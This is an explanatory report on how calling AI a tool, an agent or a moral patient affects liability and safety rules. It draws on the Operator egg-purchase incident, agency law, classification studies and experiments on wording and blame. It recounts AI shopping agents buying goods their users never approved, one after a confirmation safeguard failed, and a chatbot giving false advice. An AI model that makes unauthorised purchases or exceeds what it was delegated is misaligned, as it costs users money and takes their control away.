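# How classifying AI as a tool, an agent or a moral patient affects safety regulation

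## What does it mean to call AI a tool, an agent or a patient?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a mind, such as writing, planning and diagnosing illness. Legislators and standards bodies have to decide what kind of thing an AI system is before they can write rules for it. Three common answers are that it is a tool, an agent or a moral patient. A *tool* is a thing whose effects people attribute to whoever makes, sells or uses it. An *agent* is something that people treat as acting. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong and to which they owe duties, as they do to a child. The choice matters for safety regulation because each answer suggests that a different party has the duty to prevent harm.

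A small case from February 2025 shows the problem. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes trying out Operator, a program from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. Fowler logged Operator in to his grocery accounts, which held his saved credit cards, and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, then moved to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen there while he was away from his computer. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43. Fowler had never asked it to buy anything. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask the user to confirm a purchase, but that safeguard failed.

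Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, considers an AI agent that stays within its budget but gets its user's wishes wrong. The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the firm that processed the payment. She writes that no rule decides which of them should bear it.

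The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats disputes between a user and a bank as largely settled in the United States. By its account, users who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, bear the consequences unless they have told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Disputes between the user and the company that supplies the AI are still unsettled.

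Even the settled part depends on a classification. In the federal rule on debit cards and bank transfers, the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a "person other than the consumer" initiates without authority (*§ 1005.2 Definitions*). A "person" is a human being or an organisation. The official commentary adds that a consumer who gives account access to a person, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable if that person goes beyond what the consumer authorised.

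How that text applies to a shopping program depends on how the program is classified. If it is the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer and has at most a complaint about a faulty product. If it is like the relative who overstepped, the consumer is liable to the bank and has a complaint about disobeyed instructions, although the program is not a "person" as the rule defines one. If it is OpenAI's tool, then OpenAI, which is a "person" under the rule, spent the money. The consumer probably has to pay the bank in all three cases, but the claim against OpenAI differs.

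Fowler's purchase went on a credit card, so a different rule applies. Goodwin explains that a card payment counts as authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, but that a consumer can also dispute charges for goods he did not accept. In practice the merchant then bears the loss, even though it only filled an order.

### Three senses of "agent"

Most of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers each use to mean something different.

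In the technical sense, which is the least demanding, an AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of the whole field of AI as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and ...". List calls an entity an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act to bring its surroundings closer to what it wants. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen. Operator had a record of prices, had a goal involving cheap eggs and could click on things. It therefore met List's test, at least if one follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom List discusses, in counting anything as an intentional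 agent when treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. List concedes that some weaker AI systems are better seen as advanced tools.

The legal sense is much narrower. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which sets out the US common law of agency, defines a legal agent as a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can bind the principal to contracts with outsiders and owes the principal duties such as loyalty, care and obedience. On this view, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, and it cannot be a legal agent unless the law makes it a legal person, an entity that can hold rights or duties as a company can.

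*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares these two senses and finds one important overlap. Computer science and agency law both deal with incomplete instructions, and both have developed ways to keep an agent within what the person instructing it wanted. Computer scientists have paid far less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders who deal with the software. Loyalty could become a problem in online shopping, for example. OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents in November 2026 and, Wagman notes, takes no cut from merchants for now. If that changes, the company whose software chooses the shop will earn money from some shops and not others. A human buyer's agent with that conflict of interest would have to tell the client.

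In the moral sense, an agent is something that can deserve blame. Philosophers usually require that it can choose freely and tell right from wrong, which is why people don't blame a cat for killing a bird, even though the cat acts. List also treats moral agency as more demanding than intentional agency.

Arguments go wrong when they switch from one of these senses to another. In the best-known example, a customer sued Air Canada over false advice from its chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this outright (University of Sydney, 2026). The airline had tried to draw a legal conclusion from the technical fact that the chatbot produced sentences on its own. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, a California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who built, altered or used an AI from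 blaming the AI itself for a harm.

The slide towards moral agency is more a matter of tone. Fowler wrote that Operator "went rogue". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that in November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list, and that when he pressed his AI agent for a reason, it produced the words "that's on me". People say this when they mean to cover a loss, but the program had no money of its own to do that.

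Databases can contain the same confusion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a public record of Fowler's purchase, lists Operator both as the system and as one of the parties alleged to have developed and deployed it. An automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause of the risk. Anyone who later counts incidents by cause will therefore count this one under AI, and this kind of field is becoming so built into the form that its users no longer notice the choice behind it.

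People also make the opposite error, which gets less attention. They reason that because a program cannot deserve blame, it did not act, and so the user must have. But a carpenter controls each blow of a hammer, whereas Fowler was not even in front of the screen when Operator acted. Calling Operator a tool rules out making Operator itself pay, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI, Instacart or Fowler should.

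### Agency without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without a mind, consciousness or free will. In their account, it must be interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can change state without one; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it passes these three tests depends on the features an observer chooses to look at, which they call the "level of abstraction". An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on those features, and evil if any action violates it.

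Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They can treat a program as the source of a harm, and so as the thing to repair, disconnect or delete, without holding that it deserves blame. Engineers already do something quite similar after an accident.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends heavily on the level of abstraction, and critics have challenged this. Operator looked adaptable to Fowler because it met an obstacle at one shop and tried another. An engineer at OpenAI could describe the same episode as a fixed model turning inputs into outputs, with no change to its rules. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* bases its reply to Floridi and Sanders on this difference between the user's and the designer's views. It argues that, from the designer's view, a program controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility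 for its behaviour.

The reply is attractive to regulators because they can insist on the designer's view and fine the designer. But it fits modern AI less well than it fits a table. Nobody at OpenAI wrote Operator's behaviour line by line. The company trained a model and tested the result, and when the confirmation step failed, it had to investigate why. Holding such a company fully responsible may still be the right rule, but the argument for it would have to rest more on who profits or who can prevent the harm than on what the designer could see.

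The same disagreement appears in public debate, in less philosophical terms. The historian Yuval Harari told a television audience that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", and described it as the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) quotes this remark and rejects it. She describes AI as being framed in three ways, as a competitor to people, a collaborator with them or a tool under their control. She places Harari in the first group and chooses the third framing herself. She argues that an agent must act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, keeping one's own conduct on course) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and aims), and that current machines are capable of none of these.

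Harari and Margaryan disagree largely because they use "agent" differently. Harari's evidence concerns what AI systems do, which fits the technical sense. Margaryan's criteria come from an account of human agency and are much closer to the moral sense. Both have a point, since Operator chose a shop but did not reflect on whether it should be spending someone else's money. Forethought is the weakest of Margaryan's four criteria, because software that plans and completes an errand across several websites at least behaves as if it has forethought.

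Margaryan and Harari still disagree about the danger. Margaryan fears that talk of machine agency shifts control from ordinary people to those who design and run the machines. Harari fears that the machines themselves could take power. Someone with the first worry will want duties on companies and no rule that lets companies blame the software. The second worry leads to limits on what the software can do, whoever owns it, and a legislature could adopt both kinds of rule.

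### How the categories combine

The categories of tool, agent and moral patient can overlap. Acting, being liable and being able to be wronged are separate properties, and familiar things combine them in different ways.

| | Does it act? | Can a court hold it liable? | Can others wrong it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | No |
| Company | Yes, through its people | Yes, as a legal person | In law, yes; as a moral patient, doubtful |
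| Infant | In a limited way | As a rule, no | Yes |
| Laboratory mouse | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI agent | Yes, in the technical sense | No; only the people and companies behind it | Disputed |

The company in the table has no feelings, but courts still fine it, so liability does not require a mind. The mouse acts and can suffer, but nobody sues it, so those two traits are not enough to make something liable. The fact that AI agents act therefore does not by itself show that they should be liable, and if they are not liable, it does not follow that nobody can wrong them.

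List argues, by comparison with companies, that AI systems might one day qualify as moral agents and hold limited rights. He thinks the question of a stronger moral status would arise only if they were conscious, a possibility he calls very hypothetical. Whether developers should already take precautions for that possibility is a question of AI welfare. Floridi and Sanders note that most ethical theories assume every moral agent is also a moral patient. They suggest that something that acts on the world but cannot be affected by anything in it would be a supernatural being like Aristotle's God. But a shopping program would also be an agent without being a patient if it were accountable for harm and had no interests of its own.

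### The parts of a safety obligation

Dividing a safety obligation into five parts helps show how a category affects regulation. An obligation has a *trigger*, the event or feature that brings the duty into force; a *duty-holder*, the person or organisation on whom it falls; a *required action*; *evidence of compliance*, which lets an outsider check that the duty was met; and a *sanction* for failure.

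The card network Visa's rules for AI shopping, as Goodwin summarises them, contain all five. The trigger is that a firm lets users place orders through AI agents, and that firm is the duty-holder. It must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, keep transactions within what the user delegated and preserve records of all this. It faces network fines if it does not comply. The trigger uses the technical sense of "agent", but the duty falls on a company, whether or not the software has a mind. Customers can still sue a compliant firm for exceeding what they delegated.

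OpenAI's confirmation step for Operator looks incomplete by comparison. It had a trigger (any "significant" or irreversible action, including purchases) and a required action (asking the user), but the duty to ask fell on Operator, which is software and has nothing to lose from a penalty. OpenAI could retrain Operator or switch it off, but neither would return Fowler's $31.43. When OpenAI acknowledged the failure, it promised stricter confirmation requirements, which improve the required action but add no sanction. For a rule's penalty to hurt anyone, the duty-holder must be a person or an organisation.

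Even when a rule names the right duty-holder, it is hard to specify what they must do. Goodwin gives the example of an AI agent that books a connecting flight matching every preference the user stated, but with only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. It is unclear whether the agent has obeyed, because the user never mentioned connection times, but a human travel agent would have known to allow more time without being told.

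Proving what an AI agent was told to do and what it did is a separate problem. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the AI provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show a charge. All three can be accurate without connecting the charge to the task. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require a type of AI agent it calls "custodial user agents" to keep real-time records of what they do for users. As Luitel reads it, the bill would not expressly require records that can be linked across the companies involved, which a court would need in the shirt case.

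Classifying an AI system as a moral patient would change safety rules more drastically, because people would owe the duty to the system itself. A sign that the system can suffer might trigger that duty. The duty might then forbid deletion as a harm, whereas Floridi and Sanders's scheme uses deletion as a sanction.

Regulators can sometimes decide who holds a duty without classifying the AI. Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards and moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses onto whichever party had not adopted the technology, which gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade. By Wagman's test, OpenAI would probably pay for the eggs, since it built the confirmation step and was the only party that could fix it.

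## How do classification systems change what institutions do?

A court can put off deciding what Operator is by asking who could most cheaply have prevented Fowler's purchase. Most institutions cannot put it off for long, because staff who record an incident must enter a cause, and staff who handle a complaint must send it to a department. Scholars of science and technology have studied such choices for decades, mostly in medicine, public administration and natural history. Their findings give some idea of what to expect when regulators classify AI.

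*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) studies how bureaucracies sort diseases, races and jobs. It defines a classification system as a set of boxes, real or metaphorical, into which people put things to get some work done. An ideal system would follow consistent principles, put each thing in exactly one box and have a box for everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that met all three requirements. A library, for instance, may follow a standard catalogue but keep its bestsellers on a rental shelf and lock up its rare books, so a book's place depends on two systems.

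### How a category disappears into a form

Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list that health authorities around the world use to record illnesses and causes of death. The original list had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. The size of the paper therefore limited comparisons of national death rates.

More boxes would not have solved the problem. A 1927 manual on deaths with several simultaneous causes listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and instructions for every combination would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Most doctors find death certificates boring, and studies show that they favour certain codes, which vary by region. Autopsies often contradict the causes of death they record.

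Some entries also settle moral questions. Counting infant deaths requires deciding when a life begins, and a statistical committee did so by the number of attempted breaths and the weight of the fetus or infant. A clerk can apply that rule without taking a side on abortion, and people who read the resulting table have no reason to think about the dispute. The rule has become an *infrastructural category*, one built so deeply into forms, databases and procedures that its users stop noticing it as a choice. Bowker and Star compare such a category to a light switch, which people think about only when they can't find it.

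The ICD also has *residual categories* for whatever the scheme does not recognise. "Not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the list but never as a top-level heading. The designers spread it out so that uncertainty would not be concentrated under one disease or in one place. But this scattering also makes it harder to tell how much the scheme is missing.

Over time, categories and the things people sort into them can come to fit each other, which Bowker and Star call convergence. American psychoanalysts had to bill insurers in the terms of the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, although its biomedical approach conflicts with their theory. They began using its labels as shorthand among themselves. One academic and her analyst chose her diagnosis together each year. They needed one that would sound serious to the insurer but not harm her if it leaked, and settled on obsessive-compulsive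 because they thought no university would hold that against anyone.

Convergence can make a bad category look accurate. If doctors record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, their records will show that every illness is physical. A regulator who relied on incident records like the one for Fowler's eggs, which lists "AI" as the main cause, could likewise overlook failed confirmation steps.

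### When a life does not fit

The worst case in the book is South Africa under apartheid. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required every inhabitant to have a racial category, which determined where they could live, work and go to school. The main groups were European, Asiatic, "Coloured" (the regime's word for people of mixed descent) and "Bantu" (its word for black Africans). The census director made the first assignments from the 1951 census returns.

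Apartheid's racial classification scheme needed sharp boundaries that had no scientific basis. Officials judged people by appearance and by "general acceptance and repute", which they established by asking employers, clergy and neighbours how they saw the person. Bowker and Star recount that some officials felt people's earlobes, and that police pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed. The law was supposed to provide strict definitions that a person either met or failed, but the people enforcing it judged by resemblance to a typical case, and officials could use whichever method suited them.

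Sandra Laing grew up with white parents and went to an all-white boarding school. In 1966, when she was ten, the school expelled her for being Coloured. She could now legally stay in her parents' house only as a registered servant. Her parents appealed as far as the Supreme Court, and after two years the state reclassified her as white, but other white parents still did not want her in class with their children. By 1983 she was living with a black man and had applied for another reclassification so that the relationship would be legal.

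Bowker and Star call this *torque*, the twisting of a person's life when a formal category conflicts with their history, family or surroundings. It could happen when two laws classified the same person differently. A child with an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area because one act classified the child by the father's group. At sixteen, the child received an identity card under another act, which generally used the less privileged parent's group, and might then have to leave home.

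Roughly 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. Appeals took fourteen months on average. A family that sent a child to a Coloured school in the meantime risked creating evidence that the child was Coloured, so some chose correspondence courses. The authorities detained two preschool children for three years while deciding their race. Staff at one hospital could place an unconscious woman in neither the European nor the Coloured ward, so they put her alone in a side ward.

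As far as anyone knows, any torque from classifying an AI system falls on the people around it, since the system has no childhood or marriage for a category to disrupt. A shopper whose program buys something against instructions may find that the bank recognises only authorised payments and fraud, when the purchase feels like neither. Although the stakes are far smaller than in South Africa, the shopper too has to describe what happened in terms that do not fit it.

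### Cooperation without agreement

Some classifications have no authority enforcing them. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where people with very different goals did science together. Annie Alexander, the heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded and paid for the museum in 1908 because she wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors cared about conservation and enjoyed the camping trips. The university wanted prestige, as long as Alexander kept funding the museum, and the backwoods trappers who supplied some of the animals mostly wanted money.

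Grinnell standardised these people's methods without convincing them of his theory. Collectors had to write down the habitat and time of each capture in a set format, which they could do without knowing any evolutionary biology. Even this took some bargaining. Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to get trappers to kill an animal without hitting it on the head and breaking the skull, and that the extra care she demanded in skinning annoyed them.

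Star and Griesemer use the museum to explain *boundary objects*, things or concepts that several groups share and work with while each understands them differently. A boundary object is loosely defined in common use, and each group gives it a tighter definition for its own work. They describe four types:

- A *repository*, such as the museum's collection, lets each group take out what it needs.
- An *ideal type*, such as the concept of a species, describes no single specimen exactly and is vague enough for everybody to use.
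- *Coincident boundaries* enclose different contents. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but showed ecological "life zones".
- A *standardised form*, such as the one collectors filled in for each animal, carries the same information from one place to another.

Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object"), names three components of a boundary object. People must be able to interpret the object in different ways, their work and information needs must give it a structure, and they must move back and forth between the loose shared version and their own tailored ones. She complains that much of the later literature kept only the flexible interpretation. On that reading, almost anything that two groups see differently would count as a boundary object.

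Many things don't meet all three requirements. The word "agent", for example, has many interpretations, but computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers mostly use it in separate work. Air Canada made a bad legal argument by carrying one field's meaning of the word into another. A shared record of an online order is a better candidate for a boundary object, because the shop can use it to send the goods, the payment service to move the money and the AI provider to check what its software did. In Luitel's example of the unwanted shirt, the companies lack a boundary object because they have only their separate records.

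The idea also has limits that matter for law. Bowker and Star think it is most useful for cooperation between relatively equal parties, and less useful where one side imposes its standards on the others. Star, quoted by Samuel Moore, notes that administrators and regulatory agencies often try to control the movement between loose and tailored versions and to make them equivalent. A regulator may have good reason to do this, since a vague duty is hard to enforce, but the groups involved may lose the flexibility that allowed them to work together.

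### Can a label change the thing it labels?

People can change in response to how they are classified. Star and Griesemer point out that people who belong to several social worlds can react to their position, whereas objects, such as labelled museum specimens, cannot. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) calls the people whom scientists study "moving targets" because the investigation changes them, so they are no longer quite the same kind of people as before. This is the *looping effect*. Tsou (2025) gives the example of people diagnosed with depression who act in line with prevailing stereotypes of it. If enough of them change, psychiatrists may have to revise the category.

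Hacking contrasts classifying people with classifying things in physics, where calling something a quark does not change it. People can know and understand how they are classified and adjust their behaviour to it, according to *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science*. For example, patients diagnosed with multiple personality disorder often come to show the traits of others with the same diagnosis. Such changes in behaviour can also stabilise a category. Laimann (2020) argues in *Capricious Kinds* that the debate over Hacking has concentrated on instability and has trouble accounting for this stabilising feedback. If patients behave as their diagnosis suggests they should, doctors will find the diagnosis well supported, even though it helped produce the evidence.

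Language models fall somewhere between quarks, which are unaffected by how people classify them, and patients, who may change their behaviour after a diagnosis. The models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including science fiction, product reviews and papers about what AI might do. A developer then typically tells the trained model that it is an AI assistant. That label could prompt behaviour that the training text associates with AI, much as a diagnosis can bring a stereotype to mind. People then write about how the model behaved, and some of that writing ends up in the training data for later models.

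This resembles Hacking's loop but differs in three ways. A patient can change throughout life, while the trained part of a model usually stays fixed until the developer trains it again, so most of the looping would happen between versions. The developer can also interrupt the loop by filtering the text or rewarding different behaviour. Finally, people disagree about whether a model understands a classification as a patient does. This last difference matters least for safety, because a label that changes what software does is a concern whether or not the software understands it.

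Other effects are easily mistaken for looping. The shopping agent that ordered 72 unwanted eggs wrote "that's on me", but people often say this about themselves, so the model could have learned the phrase without any description of how AI is supposed to behave. Researchers could test for looping by training otherwise identical models on different descriptions of AI, some of obedient tools and some of scheming agents, and comparing how the models act on tasks that neither set of texts mentions. They would train a control group on similar stories about humans. If only the descriptions of AI changed the models' behaviour, that would be good evidence for something like looping.

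Classification can also change AI products more simply, through companies' responses, without affecting how a model represents itself. Bowker and Star remark that once a film has an X rating, its director has a strong incentive to make it really X-rated. Similarly, if a law placed duties on software that completes purchases, a developer could avoid them by having its program fill the basket and leave the last click to the user.

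### Is "AI" one thing?

All of this assumes that there is something called AI to classify, which the anthropologist Lucy Suchman questions. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she asks how people came to treat AI as a thing, even while arguing about it. She draws on the philosopher of science Helen Verran's phrase "hardening of the categories", and links the settled image of AI to further investment in the techniques behind it.

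Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, quotes passages from Suchman's commentary in which she describes "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets. She argues that the term suggests something specific while escaping definition, and that this "strategic vagueness" serves the people promoting it. On this view, asking whether AI is a tool, an agent or a moral patient would already be a mistake, because the question assumes that the term refers to something specific.

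Her objection to debating AI in general terms has merit. A spam filter, a medical image classifier and Operator have little in common that would help in writing a safety rule, and a regulator who starts with "AI" may spend years defining it. Her objection also applies to boundary objects, because a vague shared term may help everyone cooperate but can help sellers more than others.

The objection is weaker against rules that name an activity. Visa's duties begin when a firm lets its users place orders through AI agents, and "software that chooses what to buy" could replace "AI agents" with little change in meaning. But regulators can't avoid categories altogether, because "software that chooses what to buy" is also a category, and someone will have to decide whether it includes a program that only reorders the same coffee.

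### Three claims to test on AI

These studies suggest three claims about AI regulation that evidence could support or refute.

One claim is that *a shared term lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means*. This can be tested on a definition that many bodies have adopted, such as the definition of "AI system" that standards bodies and legislators now share. If the claim is right, these bodies should apply the definition differently and still be able to work together using it. The claim would fail if they had meant the same thing from the start, or if their joint work stopped until they agreed on a meaning. Given what Bowker and Star write about equal parties, the claim should hold better for voluntary standards than for laws with fines.

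Another claim is that *things that fit nowhere escape duties*. The rule on bank transfers gives this some support, since its definition of a "person" doesn't cover a shopping program. South Africa seems to show the opposite, because people who did not fit a category faced additional hearings and tests, and some waited years for a decision. The outcome depends on whether things are allowed by default. Something that fits no category escapes duties where everything is allowed unless a rule names it, but it is blocked where nothing is allowed without a category, as with a new medicine that needs approval before sale. For AI, then, the claim should hold only where duties attach to a list of named categories. One could test this by looking for systems that such a list misses and checking whether a general law, such as one on consumer protection, covers them anyway.

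Finally, *categories are hard and expensive to change once people have built them into procedures*. In October 1997, the US government decided to let people choose more than one race on the census and other federal forms. Bowker and Star conservatively estimate the cost at several million dollars. Supporters had marched on Washington for the change, while many civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy.

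A government that controls the whole register can change its categories faster. In South Africa, the neighbours of David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, swore affidavits that they accepted him as white, and he received a white identity card. Bowker and Star report that parliament responded by amending the act, so that the board would classify people by the descent they claimed. How hard a category is to change therefore probably depends on how many other organisations have copied it and who would lose by the change. For AI, one could test this by comparing how long it takes to amend a definition soon after its adoption with how long it takes once companies and other governments have written it into their contracts, forms and software. If the later amendments were just as quick and easy, the claim would be wrong.

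## Does the label alone change whom people hold responsible?

The label given to an AI system could change how people judge that system after something goes wrong. Psychologists test this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same system and asking each group who is responsible for what happened.

One of the best-known experiments was based on the sale of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's auctioned for $432,500 in October 2018, having estimated it at $10,000. A machine learning program had generated the image, and Christie's told the public that it "was created by an artificial intelligence". But Obvious, a Parisian art collective, had picked the image, printed it and marketed it. The collective had apparently used lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer, but it kept all the money.

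In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues gave about 320 people a story based on this sale. One group read about a tool that a human artist used, while the other read about an AI artist that took its own actions. The second description fits the technical sense of "agent", with some human-like language added. The art either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and brought a fine. Participants then rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 of winnings or fines among the humans.

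People who read the agent version gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the artist. They also gave more to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm. The paper reports test statistics instead of standardised effect sizes, but with two equal groups these shifts come to between 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. The shifts in money were larger, at 0.5 to 0.6. (The printed p-value for the AI's share, 0.0004, doesn't match its test statistic, which implies about 0.005.)

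In this study, describing the software as an agent moved responsibility from the artist who used it towards the person who built it, although participants in both groups still held the artist most accountable. This differs from the common worry that such a description leads people to hold no human responsible. If the same shift happened with shopping agents, calling them "agents" would move some responsibility from OpenAI's customers to OpenAI.

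However, the two stories differed in more than wording. A human manipulated the tool, while the AI artist acted independently, and people may reasonably hold someone less responsible for a machine they did not direct. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the wording.

### Changing a single term

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing the label alone. Its 397 participants, mostly in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions, with no other information about it. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 36% in how tangible, 18% in how competent, 14% each in how controllable and how human-like, and 11% in how complex.

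Some of this reflects what the words mean, since a computer is a physical object and an algorithm is not. But people also thought "artificial intelligence" was more human-like than systems described by most of the other terms, and less controllable than a "computer program". Either belief could plausibly affect whom they blame.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about either assigning maintenance work in a factory or evaluating call-centre staff from recordings. Six groups read that a system did the task, each with a different term for it, and a seventh read that a human manager did. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the system ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 across the terms for evaluating staff, but only from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning work. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six terms for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning work, so a company would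 need different terms to get the best ratings for each task.

The term made no detectable difference to a seven-question measure of procedural justice. In the first experiment, it also did not affect whether people expected the system to beat a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

The maintenance scenario came from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who found no significant difference between trust in an algorithm and trust in a human manager. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but not with the other four terms. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee used, so terminology can't be the whole reason the results differed.

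Langer and colleagues measured trust and fairness but did not ask who was to blame when the system failed. Someone might distrust an "artificial intelligence" and still blame only the company that installed it.

### Minds that act and minds that feel

Research on mind perception, meaning how people judge what kind of mind something has, suggests why the word "agent" might affect blame. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) showed people photographs and short descriptions of various characters and asked about the characters' mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions, which the paper called agency and experience. Agency covers self-control, memory, planning and thought, while experience covers hunger, fear, pain and joy.

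The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for doing harm, and the more experience they saw in it, the less willing they were to hurt it. In this report's terms, the first judgement treats the character as a moral agent and the second treats it as a moral patient.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar link in a separate study that did not vary the wording. Participants whose ratings of the art program's human-likeness were above the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. The two ratings were more strongly correlated when the artwork had broken the law (0.50) than when it had sold well (0.21).

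Two dimensions may be too few to describe how people think about minds. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called the two-dimension conclusion premature and proposed three dimensions, body, heart and mind, which later researchers often use. The difference matters for AI because people may credit a chatbot with reasoning but not feelings, or with feelings but not bodily sensations.

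Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models, the technology behind chatbots, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they assigned 470 Americans to watch either a five-minute video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Participants then rated the models on forty mental capacities, using a seven-point scale.

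Only the companion video changed the ratings. It raised the average score for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and the average for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. Physiological capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale. The effect appeared again nine months later among 604 new participants. People who had just heard a case for AI companionship still rated emotional capacities very low, far from regarding the models as moral patients.

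The tool video did not make viewers attribute less of a mind to the models, perhaps because they attributed little to begin with. But its viewers trusted the models' outputs more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31), which matters for regulators who prefer the word "tool" because it sounds sober. In the second study, though, participants agreed with a fictional model's answers about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had seen. The machine video made them more sceptical only when an answer contradicted itself.

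People also come to an experiment with their own metaphors for AI. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected about 11,800 of these metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common were tool and brain (10% each), search engine (9%) and assistant (8%). Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. AI products also changed a great deal in those months, so the survey can't show whether people were responding to how companies talked about AI or to what it could now do.

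### Newer tests of blame

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. The two versions of the story differed in little except grammar. In one, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the company had created a program by which a recommendation "was generated".

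On a scale up to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. They rated the company's at 72 and 69. The researchers found an effect only when they accounted for how much experience of AI each student reported. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when it was the grammatical agent. The same kind of analysis suggested that this wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, although the company's raw average was slightly higher. The sample was small and the result unstable, so this is weak evidence that making the AI the grammatical agent leads people to hold companies less responsible.

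A much larger experiment found little or no effect. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave participants seven or eight pages of journalism and other public writing about language models or recommendation systems (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Some packets described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI were for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

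The analysis of 815 people favoured no effect, or at most a small one, of the human-like wording on judgements of responsibility, fears of losing control and confidence in safety testing. The null result is more convincing because a fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and those articles did shift people's views substantially.

Hou and colleagues may have found a smaller effect than Epstein and colleagues because Hou's participants read the human-like language as background, whereas Epstein's story about the portrait used it to describe the events that people judged. A journalist's account of one accident could therefore have more influence than years of loose talk about AI that "thinks". But Hou and colleagues tested people in a single sitting, so their study doesn't show whether repeated exposure adds up. Familiarity with AI models may matter too. In Chen and colleagues'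 second study, people who watched the companion video and then worked with a model's answers credited such models with less cognitive ability than people who only watched the video.

### What the system does

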